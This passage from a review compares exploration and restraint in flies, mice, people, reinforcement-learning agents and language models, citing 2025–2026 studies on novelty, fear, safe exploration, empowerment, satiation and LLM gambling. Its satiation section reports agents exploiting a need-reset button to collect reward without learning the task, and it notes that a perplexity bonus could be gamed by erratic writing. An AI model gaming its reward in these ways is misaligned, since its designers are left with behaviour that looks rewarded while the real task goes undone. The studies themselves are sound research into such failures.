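where q is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill. A blind guess (q = 1/50) earns nothing, a q of 0.5 earns 3.2, and certainty earns 3.9. The agent therefore learns 50 ways of moving that are easy to tell apart. This is not a reward for novelty, so its success is no evidence that flies seek novelty.

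The table shows the flies and some of the agents, each observed for about 270 minutes. The accuracies are for predicting the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead, and guessing would score 50%.

| Fly or reward | Left turns | Right turns | Accuracy from internal activity | Accuracy from recent movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine flies | 1,362 | 2,424 | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| Distinct skills (DIAYN) | 894 | 785 | 82.1% | 74.7% |
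| Novelty within an episode and over a lifetime | 76 | 121 | 65.4% | 66.3% |
| Learning progress | 10,320 | 295 | 60.3% | 72.4% |
| Prediction error | 0 | 14,997 | – | – |
| Random network distillation | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| DIAYN network before training | 195 | 189 | 53.9% | 52.3% |

Nine of the 20 rewards produced agents that never turned or turned only one way. The DIAYN agents made fewer than half as many turns as the flies, but as with the flies, some preferred left and others right. Their internal activity also predicted turns better than their recent movement did, by about the same ratio as in flies.

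The 82.1% figure measures how well the agents' activity predicted their own turns. Kutscher and colleagues did not use the agents to predict what any fly would do next.

Much of this accuracy could also come from steady habits instead of planning. Each DIAYN agent kept one skill for its whole 30-minute test, so any activity that identifies an agent that tends to turn left also predicts a left turn. The agents' unprocessed sensory input about their own bodies gave an accuracy of 79.1%.

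Habits may explain much of the flies' result too. One fly made 543 right turns and 27 left turns, while another made 2 right turns and 140 left turns. Based on the published counts, always guessing each fly's more common direction would score about 61%, not far below the 66.5% obtained from brain activity. Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of the flies' handedness to slight differences in how they were mounted on the ball, so an agent that reproduces this variety may partly be reproducing an effect of the mounting.

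The paper's title credits "hierarchical exploration", in which the agent chooses among whole behaviours and leaves the individual joints to other controllers. All 20 agents worked this way, so the comparison cannot show what the hierarchy added. The hierarchy was not enough by itself to produce fly-like behaviour, since most of the agents behaved unlike flies. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to train a DIAYN agent that controls its joints directly. They would also have to repeat the training, because each reward was tested in only one run and another run might change the ranking.

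### People and language models in Little Alchemy 2

Language models can take part in many experiments designed for people because researchers can describe the task in words. In the video game Little Alchemy 2, a player starts with water, fire, earth and air and combines two items at a time to make new ones. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work, so random attempts rarely succeed.

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared four models, each given 500 attempts, with 29,493 human players. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, discovered 177 items on average. People discovered 42 in their first 500 attempts, GPT-4o discovered 35, and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 discovered 25 and 9.

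The human players, however, could stop whenever they liked and made only about 159 attempts each. They averaged 51 discoveries, or about one in every three attempts, which is close to o1's rate. Keeping up that rate for 500 attempts is harder, because successes become rarer as the collection grows. Even so, o1 discovered more partly because it had to keep going. Lists of working combinations are also easy to find online, so o1 may have learned some of them in training.

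Pan and colleagues then used one statistical model to estimate how much two factors influenced each player's choices. The first was uncertainty, which was higher for items the player had seldom used. The second was empowerment, which in this game means how many new items an item can lead to. For example, "human" leads to 83 new items and "alien" to only one. People gave weight to both factors. GPT-4o and the Llama models relied mainly on uncertainty, while o1 gave more weight to both than people did. Making the models' sampling more random increased their use of uncertainty but not of empowerment.

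The researchers also examined the 80 successive layers of the larger Llama model. Uncertainty was clearest in layer 2 and empowerment in layer 72, but the signals most closely related to the model's choice appeared in layer 1. The researchers suggest that the model chooses before it has worked out where an item could lead. Removing the empowerment signal reduced its influence on the model's choices, as expected. Removing the uncertainty signal made most of the model's moves invalid, so that test shows little about what the signal does. Strengthening the signals did not help the model explore.

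### Slot machines that change

In *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek two slot-machine tasks (called "bandit" tasks in psychology) that people had already done. In the first, 45 people had played pairs of machines for ten turns per pair, and each machine's average payout stayed the same. In the second, 31 people had played four machines for 300 turns while the average payouts drifted up and down.

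The researchers described everyone's choices with a formula much like the one for children searching a grid:

value = expected reward + β × uncertainty + ρ (only for the machine chosen last time)

Here β is again the bonus for uncertainty, and a high ρ means that the player tends to repeat the last choice.

With two steady machines, models that reasoned before answering chose less randomly and had a higher β, which in some cases matched or exceeded people's. With four drifting machines, reasoning usually raised β too, but it stayed well below the human level. Some models had a negative β, meaning they avoided the machines they knew least about. This lowers winnings when payouts drift, because a poor machine may have improved since the last visit. People came closest to the best possible winnings in this task, ahead of the language models and three standard algorithms, although some reasoning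 models were close behind.

### Gathering evidence and using it

A player can do badly in a bandit task by trying the wrong machines or by misinterpreting the results. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. In their game, one of four buttons lights up red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. After 2 to 15 presses, the player has to name the unusual button. The presses earn nothing, so they only provide evidence.

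At the start, each button has a 25% chance of being the unusual one. If the player presses A and sees red, A's chance rises to

(0.25 × 0.9) / (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.375

If the light is green instead, A's chance falls to about 6%. Some buttons are unavailable in each round, and the best strategy is to press the available button most likely to be the unusual one. A player who pressed all four equally often would look more exploratory but learn less of what matters.

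Perfect play succeeds in 67.8% of games. The 46 people succeeded in about 61%, similar to the best language models. The table shows how many percentage points people and eight models lost to each kind of mistake when the models reasoned at length.

| | Lost by choosing poor presses | Lost by misusing the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| Language models | 5.1 | 2.9 |

People collected evidence better than the models did but interpreted it less well. Longer reasoning reduced the models' losses from misused evidence by 10.9 points, but their losses from poor button presses by only 3.0. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning chose presses that were not clearly worse than people's. The models could name an unavailable button, which people's screens did not allow. When the researchers excluded games with this error, longer reasoning still improved the models' use of evidence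 more than their choice of presses.

Guiomar and colleagues also tested Centaur, a Llama model that its developers had trained further to imitate people's choices in psychology experiments. It performed close to chance in this game, no better than similar Llama models, so it had evidently not learned a general human way of exploring.

Two other papers are consistent with this. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), language models did worse than simple programs that first explored and then exploited. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, often settled on a good spot early and spent most of its remaining attempts nearby. The youngest children in Giron and colleagues' study made the opposite mistake and explored for too long. People and models also choose different goals when they direct their own learning, according to *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026).

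The models in the Little Alchemy 2 and bandit comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, as do those that Guiomar and colleagues tested, including GPT-5. In all three studies, models that reasoned more usually did better, so people may have a smaller advantage, or none, over newer models in gathering evidence.

### Similar choices from different mechanisms

Players can score about equally well while exploring differently. Flimm and colleagues trained 180 recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one turn to the next, to play the four drifting machines. They compared the networks with the same 31 people that Zhang and colleagues used. On average, the largest networks won 1,209 points less than the best possible total and people won 1,390 less, a difference that could be due to chance. But people changed machines on 29% of turns, while the largest networks did so on only 13%.

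Across the networks, a larger bonus for uncertainty went with better results, but the people with the largest bonus switched most often and did worse than those who explored moderately. Copying the average human bonus into a network would therefore not necessarily give it human strengths.

A value fitted to a system's behaviour need not correspond to a separate part of that system. Flimm and colleagues trained their networks only to earn points, yet the largest ones behaved as if they had a bonus for uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues fitted their formula to three standard algorithms that contain no rule for repeating choices, and the fitted values indicated a tendency to repeat in all three. The algorithms repeat choices because they keep choosing the machine that looks best until new results change the ranking. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the fitted values as descriptions of behaviour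 and do not assume that people and programs think alike.

The formula may sometimes be wrong. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), a setting related to the randomness of language models' choices reached the limit the researchers had allowed. They could not tell whether the models really choose so rigidly or the formula leaves something out, such as a tendency to repeat choices.

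A close match is still useful because it rules out some explanations. For example, the people who kept returning to the 50 random pictures were not behaving like ideal information seekers, who would have lost interest. A match can also suggest where to look inside a program. Guiomar and colleagues fitted their model of behaviour to a small OpenAI model and then examined its internal activity during one game. With long reasoning, the activity moved from one button to another as the evidence changed, but with short reasoning it stayed with the first button. They did not alter this activity, so they cannot say whether it controlled the choice.

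By the three tests, a novelty reward is a plausible counterpart of whatever drew people back to the random pictures. People and novelty-driven agents both have to find rewards in unfamiliar places, and the agents' novelty reward is an identifiable component. But nobody has found a corresponding component in people or shown that changing it changes their behaviour.

Researchers could come closer to an answer by showing half the participants the 50 pictures many times beforehand, without revealing where any of them leads. If rarity attracts people, these participants should be much less drawn to the pictures. If people return because they want to learn how the maze fits together, seeing the pictures beforehand should make little difference.

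## Experiments that give reinforcement learners animal-like restraints

Researchers can rarely add or remove a single drive in a person, but they can give an artificial agent a version of an animal's restraint, such as fear or satiation, and compare it with an agent that lacks that restraint. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and one also tested mice on the same task.

### Eight mice and a robot predator

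In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) had eight thirsty mice cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water. A robot chased any mouse it detected and blew a puff of air at those it caught. The researchers then trained an agent in a simulated copy of the arena, where it could see the predator only when nothing blocked its view. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal uncaught and −1 for a puff. It used TD-MPC2, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and plans a few steps ahead.

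The mice reached the goal uncaught in 86% of runs and the agent in about 80%, but they took very different routes. The mice visited 77% of the arena, and about 70% of their paths followed the walls. They often paused near the entrance when the robot was out of sight. The agent visited 21.3% of the arena, never followed a wall and went almost straight to the goal. A single puff made mice avoid the robot from then on, whereas agents usually needed several.

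The mice were more cautious than the agent but explored more, because their detours along walls and around obstacles took them through places that the agent had no reason to enter. Similarly, slow-exploring great tits checked empty feeders more often than fast-exploring ones. The comparison between the mice and the agent shows that caution can widen exploration, but the agent had no novelty reward, and one that did might have covered more ground than the mice.

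### The effect of the designers' rewards

Han and colleagues conclude that the agent lacked an instinct for self-preservation. An alternative explanation is that it did what its rewards encouraged. Suppose a direct route takes 7 steps and carries a 10% risk of capture, while a careful route takes 14 steps and carries a 9% risk. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in the experiment, and ignoring any discount on the penalty, the routes are worth

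direct: 0.90 × 0.995⁷ − 0.10 ≈ 0.769

careful: 0.91 × 0.995¹⁴ − 0.09 ≈ 0.758

The direct route is slightly better. If capture cost 200 instead of 1, the careful route would be better by about 2 points.

The researchers made the reward and the penalty equal because a drink of water and a puff of air are both mild. But a mouse may react to a pursuer as its ancestors reacted to predators that could kill them, so the mice and the agents may, to some extent, have faced different penalties for capture. Agents trained with two other learning methods showed the same recklessness, but they had the same rewards.

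### Amplified bad experiences and a variance penalty

Han and colleagues first made the penalty effectively larger. The agent learns by repeatedly sampling past steps from a stored record, and whenever it sampled a bad experience, they multiplied the negative reward by 200. Smaller factors had little effect, and larger ones slowed training. The agent then explored more widely and sometimes followed walls, but it still did not wait at the entrance. The original penalty of −1 therefore seems to explain part of the gap.

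To produce waiting, the researchers first tried penalising surprise, which had little effect. They suggest that this also discouraged useful surprises, such as a sudden move from danger to safety. They then changed the value that the agent learns to predict. If Q(s, a) is the reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s, the new target is

r + γ × [Q(s′, π(s′)) − α × variance of Q(s′, a) across actions]

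where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the agent would choose there. The variance rose sharply when the predator appeared or came near. The penalty therefore made such situations less attractive.

Han and colleagues call this variance "uncertainty", but it also measures how much is at stake. An agent can be certain of every outcome and still have a variance of 1 if half its actions earn 1 and the other half lose 1.

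| | Mice | Original agent | Agent with both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the places mice visited | – | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Runs that began with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average steps per run | 14.0 | 7.1 | 13.9 |

The overlap measures only whether mice and agents went to the same places, not how often. The altered agent's data also came from two agents with different values of α, which may have widened the area covered. The altered agent still used the middle of the arena more than mice did. Training was unstable, and caution emerged only with particular settings, so the researchers describe the method as a proof of concept. The altered agent behaved more like a mouse, but the researchers give no success rate for it, so it was not necessarily safer.

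### Fear from examples and fear from memory

Even the altered agent could learn about capture only by being caught. Animals can also learn fear from others, and Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) tried to imitate this in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent moved through a simulated street scene in which one kind of mistake ended the episode without any penalty. They first trained a separate network on 38 short sequences that approached the danger and 38 that did not. While the agent trained, it lost reward whenever its last three views resembled the dangerous sequences closely enough.

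Episodes lasted an average of 115 steps out of a possible 150 without fear, 129 with a low threshold for fear, 135 with a middle one, and 108 with a high one. The agents almost never reached the goal in any version, and their average task reward was 0.001 or less, compared with 0.769 for a method that had expert guidance. Longer survival is therefore weak evidence of useful caution, since an agent can also survive by staying away from everything.

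An earlier version of the fear signal, based on single images, was active nearly all the time, and episodes fell to 61 steps. Sanchez and colleagues explain that because the punishment was constant, the agent did best by dying in the simulation as soon as possible, which ended the episode.

A more successful approach is to have the agent remember specific dangers. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn separate estimates of future reward and future cost. These agents try to maximize reward while keeping cost below a limit, but they often exceed the limit during training because they underestimate cost. Suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each cost estimate is independently equally likely to be 2 too high or 2 too low. The lower of the two estimates is 8 three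 times out of four and 12 otherwise, or 9 on average. An agent that picks the action with the lowest estimated cost will therefore tend to underestimate that action's cost.

To correct this, Gao and colleagues gave the agent a memory of recent states in which it had incurred a cost. They then added an extra cost to any state that resembled them:

extra cost = √(sum of similarities to the nearest remembered dangers)

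The experiments used the ten nearest remembered states. The similarity measure comes from a method for rewarding novelty, in which resemblance to remembered states lowers the reward. Here resemblance raises the penalty, so much the same method makes the agent avoid known danger instead of seeking novelty. Another rule reduces the extra penalty when the agent's estimates become too pessimistic.

Across eight simulated navigation and running tasks, agents with this memory violated the cost limit much less than comparable agents while earning similar rewards. Replacing the extra cost with a fixed amount everywhere lowered rewards and increased violations, and adding 5 produced more violations than adding 3. The benefit therefore came from adding cost where there was danger, not from greater caution in general.

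This form of learned fear passes all three tests. An agent whose mistakes during training count as harm has the same problem as an animal that must avoid a second injury. The memory is the relevant component, and replacing it with a constant changed behaviour as expected. In simulation, it works as a counterpart to learned fear, but only for dangers the agent has already met. Fear learned from examples remains only plausible because those agents rarely completed their task.

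### Exploring within a safety limit

An agent that must avoid even the first accident needs to be wary of what it does not yet understand. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, pair an exploring policy with a cautious one that designers obtain from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, the agent adds up

cost so far + predicted future cost + penalty for uncertainty

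where the prediction assumes that the cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the total reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy takes over at once.

Suppose the budget is 25 and the agent has already used 10. An unfamiliar action has a predicted cost of 8 and an uncertainty penalty of 9, which would bring the total to 27, so the agent is not allowed to try it. If experience with similar actions later reduces the penalty to 4, the total falls to 22 and the action is allowed. The range of permitted actions therefore widens as the agent learns.

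The exploring policy trains inside the agent's own model of the world, where uncertainty is rewarded. The agent is drawn to uncertainty when it plans but restrained by it when it acts. This resembles the distinction biologists draw between neophilia (attraction to novelty) and neophobia (fear of novelty). Designers can adjust the two independently, which a single novelty weight doesn't allow.

The agent in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) receives no novelty reward. It keeps a set of models of its surroundings that are plausible given what it has seen, and accepts a plan only if the plan is safe in every one. For example, if the limit on a plan's danger score is 25, and four models predict a score of 5 while a fifth predicts 60, the agent rejects the plan even though the average is only 16.

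The agent picks the plan with the highest expected reward among the safe plans from which it would learn at least a minimum amount. If it would learn enough from the plan with the highest expected reward, it does no extra exploring. When it would not learn enough from any safe plan, it stops exploring and uses the best plan it has. This stopping rule depends on what the agent knows, unlike a schedule that reduces exploration after a fixed number of steps.

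Vignola and colleagues tested a version of the method on a fast remote-controlled car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. The car started with a policy learned from recorded drives. Over three training runs, it improved on that policy while staying within a safety limit on the energy lost in collisions. It lost more energy in collisions when the researchers applied the limit only to the average of the models' predictions. In two simulated balancing tasks, the agent broke the limit when the researchers used the average, but not when they checked every model.

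Both methods must start with a safe policy, which partly substitutes for an animal's hazard prior. They can also miss good behaviour that the agent could reach only through plans that look unsafe, just as the timid mice never stayed long enough to learn that the object was harmless. A limit on average cost also permits rare disasters. If one run in 100 has a cost of 2,000 and the rest have none, the average is 20, which is within a limit of 25. A limit based on CVaR, which averages only the worst cases, would be stricter.

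*Guardian* (2025) instead uses an external rule that lists the actions allowed in each state, and the agent can choose only from those. This protection doesn't depend on the agent's estimates, but it works only against dangers that the rule covers.

Aversion to uncertainty also works in agents as a counterpart to an animal restraint, though the evidence is limited. Animals become more neophobic when they can't tell which new things are dangerous, and an agent learning on real equipment has the same difficulty. The agent's aversion depends on keeping a set of plausible models, and replacing that set with the models' average led to more harm, as predicted. The variance penalty in the mouse experiment is weaker evidence because it mixes uncertainty with high stakes.

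### Curiosity combined with competence

An agent can also become more careful without estimating danger if it is rewarded for empowerment, a measure of its control over what happens next, because it then prefers situations it can control. If three actions on firm ground reliably lead to three different results, the agent has log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of control. On ice so slippery that its choice of action makes no difference, it has zero bits.

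Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, tested empowerment in a small grid world with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. They gave a simple agent one of several rewards and let it take 10,000 steps, repeating each test five times. When rewarded for information gain, the agent discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn a pattern that wasn't there and slid into the lava. When rewarded for empowerment alone, it stayed where it started, so it never died.

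The researchers then added the two rewards together. The agent explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it had no control there. It made more discoveries per death than with either reward alone. Empowerment performed badly when Gruaz and colleagues tested it by itself, so it may be useful mainly for restraining another drive.

The benefit was smaller in an agent that had to learn from images. Its novelty reward could fail even without noise in the world, because its internal description of the scene kept changing slightly during training, which let it collect the reward while going back and forth between a few places. In later tests on new layouts, novelty and information gain worked better where events were predictable, and empowerment worked better where they were random. The combinations generally did at least as well as the best single reward.

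There is some evidence that people also combine the two drives. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and artificial agents in Crafter, an open-ended video game. People who made more progress in exploring tended to encounter more varied states and have more empowerment, but information gain was not consistently related to progress. Variety rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that designers might therefore reward variety early and empowerment later.

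Competence passes the problem test in any environment where an agent can lose control and come to harm. The empowerment term is an identifiable component, and adding it reduced deaths as predicted, at least in the simple agent. It is a plausible but not yet working counterpart of the human drive for competence, because the evidence from people is only correlational and the effect was weaker in the agent that learned from images.

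### A satiation reward with a reset button

Satiation should change how long an agent keeps wanting something, whereas fear, caution and competence change where it goes. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward for relieving its internal needs. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives such agents bodies whose condition affects how well the agents can look after them. In most programs, though, a need is just a number that the designer chose.

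In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) asked whether an agent would misuse such a reward if it could relieve its needs directly. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started every episode at 0.5 and grew slightly with each step, up to 1. A new view reduced the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or using a door reduced the matching need by as much as 1.

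The agent's total drive was the sum of the squared needs, and its reward was the fall in drive at each step:

drive = (explore)² + (grasp)² + (open)²

satiation reward = drive before − drive after

At the start the drive is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, picking up the key reduces one need to zero, which lowers the drive to 0.50 and earns 0.25. Dropping the key and picking it up again earns something only after the need has grown back, and that growth has already cost the agent the same amount. Over a whole episode the intermediate values cancel, leaving

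total satiation reward = drive at the start − drive at the end

Since drive can't fall below zero, the total can't exceed 0.75. Discounting does not raise this cap.

Metoyer then turned an action that normally did nothing into one that reset all three needs to zero. Pressing this "button" at the start earned the full 0.75 at once. Across four versions of the experiment, agents with the button learned the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, agents succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

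In one version, agents with no satiation reward at all learned the main task in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the reward without the button raised this to 20, and adding the button as well reduced it to 1. A satisfaction signal that the agent could fill by itself was therefore worse than none. Charging for each press removed the problem:

| Cost per press | Runs that learned the task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
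| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had predicted that about 3 of 20 runs would succeed with a penalty of 0.1. All 20 succeeded, although their agents learned more slowly than agents without the button.

### Why the capped reward failed

The cap was meant to remove the incentive to cheat instead of solving the main task, and it did. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then solve the main task, which could earn at least 1.46 after discounting in each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked.

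However, although the cap limited how much the agent could earn from the button, earning it was still easy. An agent choosing at random among seven actions presses the button about 91 times in a full episode. This keeps its needs low, so it should collect most of the 0.75 without learning anything. The trained agents still chose nearly at random, and they collected 93–96% of the maximum satiation reward.

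Metoyer suggests that the frequent relief also made reaching the goal count for little in training. Near-random agents seldom reached it, and the training method scaled each reward against the others in the same batch. He did not test this explanation, but it fits the fact that only 7 of the 77 runs that found the goal and later failed had ever partly learned the task. The button mostly prevented agents from learning the task, rather than drawing them away from it after they had learned it.

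When their needs grew slowly, the agents pressed the button less often than a random agent would, so they were not obviously addicted to it either. The effect of the charge is also consistent with near-random behavior. At 0.1 points a press, 91 presses deduct about 9 points, far more than the 0.75 on offer. At 0.01, they deduct about 0.9, barely more than the cap.

### Satiation did not improve exploration

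Without the button, the satiation reward helped agents learn because it rewarded the actions that mattered, picking up the key and opening the door. The benefit did not come from needs that kept returning. Agents whose needs refilled took a median of about 312,000 steps to learn the task, and agents whose needs did not refill took about 283,000, a difference that was not significant. When Metoyer removed the needs linked to the key and the door, leaving only the need for new views, agents learned the task in 11 of 20 runs with slow refilling and in none with faster refilling. With a standard novelty reward, they learned it in 17 of 20.

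Agents also showed a kind of perseveration when their needs grew faster. In the main task without the button, 18 of 20 agents kept picking up and dropping the key when needs grew by 1/30 a step, but none of 20 did when needs grew by 1/160. Repeating these actions relieved one need but left the other two high, and in the trained agents that Metoyer checked, it earned far less reward than solving the task would have. The behavior did not last in the second task.

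Satiation passes the problem test, because an agent with several rewards needs some way to stop one from crowding out the rest, as exploration did in Pokémon Red. The needs and their growth rates are identifiable components. Results on the intervention test have been poor, since refilling brought no measurable benefit and faster growth made behaviour more repetitive. Satiation should make agents explore less after satisfying their need for new views and more as the need returns. Metoyer did not measure this, so satiation is so far at most a plausible counterpart.

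Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, proposes a way to end a drive without needs that refill. His agent would choose goals according to how much better they should turn out than it currently predicts:

pull of a goal = actual expected reward − the agent's current estimate

If reaching the end of a maze is worth 1 and the agent expects 0.2, the pull is the difference, 0.8. Once the agent has learned to expect 1, the pull is zero and it moves on to another goal. Gershman compares this to how people get used to good fortune. He argues that such an agent would gain nothing by treating everything as rewarding, because its expectations would rise to match. His proposal is theoretical and includes no experiments.

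An agent that could erase its estimates might still defeat this restraint, because old goals would become attractive again, just as erasing a record of visited places would make every place new. Metoyer tested only the resetting of needs, not whether agents would misuse a novelty reward whose memory they could erase.

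## Evidence from language-model agents

When researchers gave agents fear, competence or satiation, the drives were visible in the code. Most language-model agents have no reward for novelty, so they may not seek it at all. Developers could still instil the tendency by accident, because agents that try unfamiliar options may succeed more often, and training strengthens behaviour that succeeds.

### Five conditions for curiosity

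*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* sets out conditions for something more demanding than novelty seeking. To count as curious, an agent must

1. predict how its environment will respond to its actions, not just what text it will itself produce;
2. improve those predictions during the task because of what it observes;
3. choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions;
4. keep the improvement after the observations have dropped out of its context, the limited amount of text a language model can take into account at once; and
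5. decide for itself what to investigate.

The fifth condition applies only to open-ended work. An agent that meets the other four is curious about a subject that somebody else chose.

A curious agent investigating a new material would keep several competing hypotheses and run the experiment that best separates them. If two hypotheses predict the same melting point but only one predicts that the material conducts electricity, the agent should test its conductivity. A less curious agent could generate many guesses, test them in any order and add each failure to its context.

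According to the paper, current agents explore in the first way. Their weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed while they work, even when more random sampling, several attempts at an answer or a search through documents changes the output. Saving notes does not necessarily help. The agent Voyager stores code that has worked, and the agent Reflexion stores written reflections on its failures. Neither scores its own predictions about the environment, so neither can use poor predictions as a reason to choose an action.

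### Learning within the context

One objection is that a model's predictions can improve while its weights stay fixed. After reading the results of ten rounds of a game, a model may predict the eleventh better than it predicted the first. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* accepts that this in-context learning could meet the first two conditions, but argues that agents still choose actions to complete the task rather than to improve their predictions, and that they lose what they learned when the text drops out of the context.

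The point about losing text is weaker for agents that save notes and read them later, and the paper concedes that a system with a memory could meet the conditions, so most of the disagreement is about the third condition. In Zhang and colleagues' slot-machine tasks, several reasoning models favoured the machines they had the least information about, which seems to satisfy this condition. But those models may have learned that exploring wins points, without having any separate interest in information.

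The paper also says that when the relevant computation might be hidden inside a network, the right verdict is that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that it is absent. By that standard, its broad claim about current agents holds for systems like Reflexion, whose design leaves out a necessary part, but is too strong for agents in general. The paper proposes these tests for hidden cases:

| Condition | Test |
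|---|---|
| Predict the environment | The agent predicts the result of an action before taking it, and researchers score the prediction |
| Learn from observations | Its errors on new cases fall more than those of an agent that did not see the observations |
| Act to learn | It prefers the more informative of two equally useful actions, but not after researchers remove the signal thought to cause the preference |
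| Keep the improvement | Its accuracy survives the loss of its context, but not the loss of its stored notes as well |

An agent could fail all four tests and still seek novelty. The Pokémon agent seeks it using only a record of where it has been, without making predictions. A simpler test would offer a language-model agent two tools that do a job equally well, one familiar and one new, and check whether any preference for the new tool fades with use. Engländer's agents often ignored the solutions they came across, which gives little reason to expect a strong preference. However, that experiment measured whether agents used a discovery rather than whether newness attracted them.

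### A bonus for unusual text

Some developers do add a reward that they describe as curiosity. CDE, the method for training reasoning models, gives a bonus based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a piece of text is to the model that wrote it. If the model gave its n words the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the standard definition is

perplexity = exp[−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n]

Suppose a model writes two solutions to a problem, and both reach the same correct answer. It gave every word in the first a probability of 0.5, so the perplexity is 2, and every word in the second a probability of 0.2, so the perplexity is 5. The second solution earns the larger bonus.

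If a coding agent with this kind of bonus runs a command to check a program, it gets the same bonus for writing the command whether the result reveals a serious bug or is exactly what it expected. The bonus therefore rewards the agent for writing unusual output rather than for learning something new about the world. A model could increase its bonus by writing erratically, so the reward for correct answers has to counteract this incentive.

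The bonus may still be useful, because training can settle too early on one way of solving problems. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* cites a study of research agents in which more varied ideas made the agents more robust, since one idea could succeed where another failed. An agent can get this benefit by trying many things, without knowing which of them would teach it most.

### Rewards for changing a belief

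AutoDiscovery, a system that looks for findings in existing datasets, rewards something closer to information gain. It records a language model's stated confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The change in confidence determines the reward, which guides the search for further hypotheses.

For example, the model might give a hypothesis a 30% chance of being true before the experiment and 80% afterwards. AutoDiscovery's measure of the change is Bayesian surprise, which in its simplest form is the earlier formula for information gain with the old and new probabilities swapped. Here it comes to

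0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.7) ≈ 0.53

If the model's belief in a hypothesis stays at 30%, the surprise is zero, however oddly the model worded the hypothesis. But the reward is only as reliable as the belief, so a fluke in the data could shift the belief and lead to a reward for a false discovery.

This reward is at least a plausible counterpart of information-seeking in people and animals. A research agent can't test every hypothesis, so it has to choose. Because the reward is an identifiable component, researchers could replace it with a random number and see whether the agent chooses worse experiments.

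WorldLLM writes hypotheses in ordinary language about how its environment works and revises them as it acts. It has no task reward, and prediction error worked best as its intrinsic reward. Learning progress did worse because it was hard to estimate. Bhaskara and Wang also found it hard to estimate on their grid.

Evolutionary program search mostly uses novelty as a means to higher scores. In systems such as FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, and the search favours programs that score higher on a task people defined. A new program is valuable only if it scores well or leads to one that does. The AI Scientist, which generates and tests research hypotheses, also works within a framework that people supply. AutoDiscovery comes closest to the fifth condition because it chooses its own questions, although people choose the datasets.

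### Slot machines that lose money

Several experiments on gambling by language models seem at first to concern sensation seeking. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models a slot machine with a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. A $10 bet returned $9 on average, so a player who knew the odds would do best not to play. The models were small or inexpensive ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, all far weaker than the leading models of late 2026.

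Each model started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, the bankruptcy rate ranged from 0% to 3.1% across models. When the models could bet any amount from $5 to $100, it ranged from 5% to 72%. After a loss, the share of their money that the models bet rose by 58% on average when they chose the amount, compared with 10% when bets were fixed. A fixed bet becomes a larger share of a shrinking balance, so only the difference between these figures reflects a choice.

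Larger bets can bankrupt a player sooner, so the researchers ran another comparison in which the fixed stake equalled the maximum that the other players could choose. Three models still went bankrupt more often, on average, when they chose their own stakes. To find out why, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a little more freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| The game sets a stake of $70 | 2% |
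| The model chooses a stake up to $70 once | 5% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% |
| The model chooses again each round, up to $100 | 80% |

The harm came from letting the model choose its stake again after a loss. With a fixed stake, it usually stopped at its first loss, but when it could revise the stake, it played about 16 rounds. Part of this gap may be arithmetic, since a player who loses $70 of $100 cannot place another $70 bet. In a similar comparison, the model placed no bet in 44 of 100 fixed-stake games, so the rule also affected whether it started playing.

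### Goals that move

In each round of a second task, the models could leave safely or take one of three gambles that all lost money on average. Prompts that asked the model to set its own target balance and stopping point raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. They also made the models choose the most variable gamble more often, although it had the same expected loss as the least variable one.

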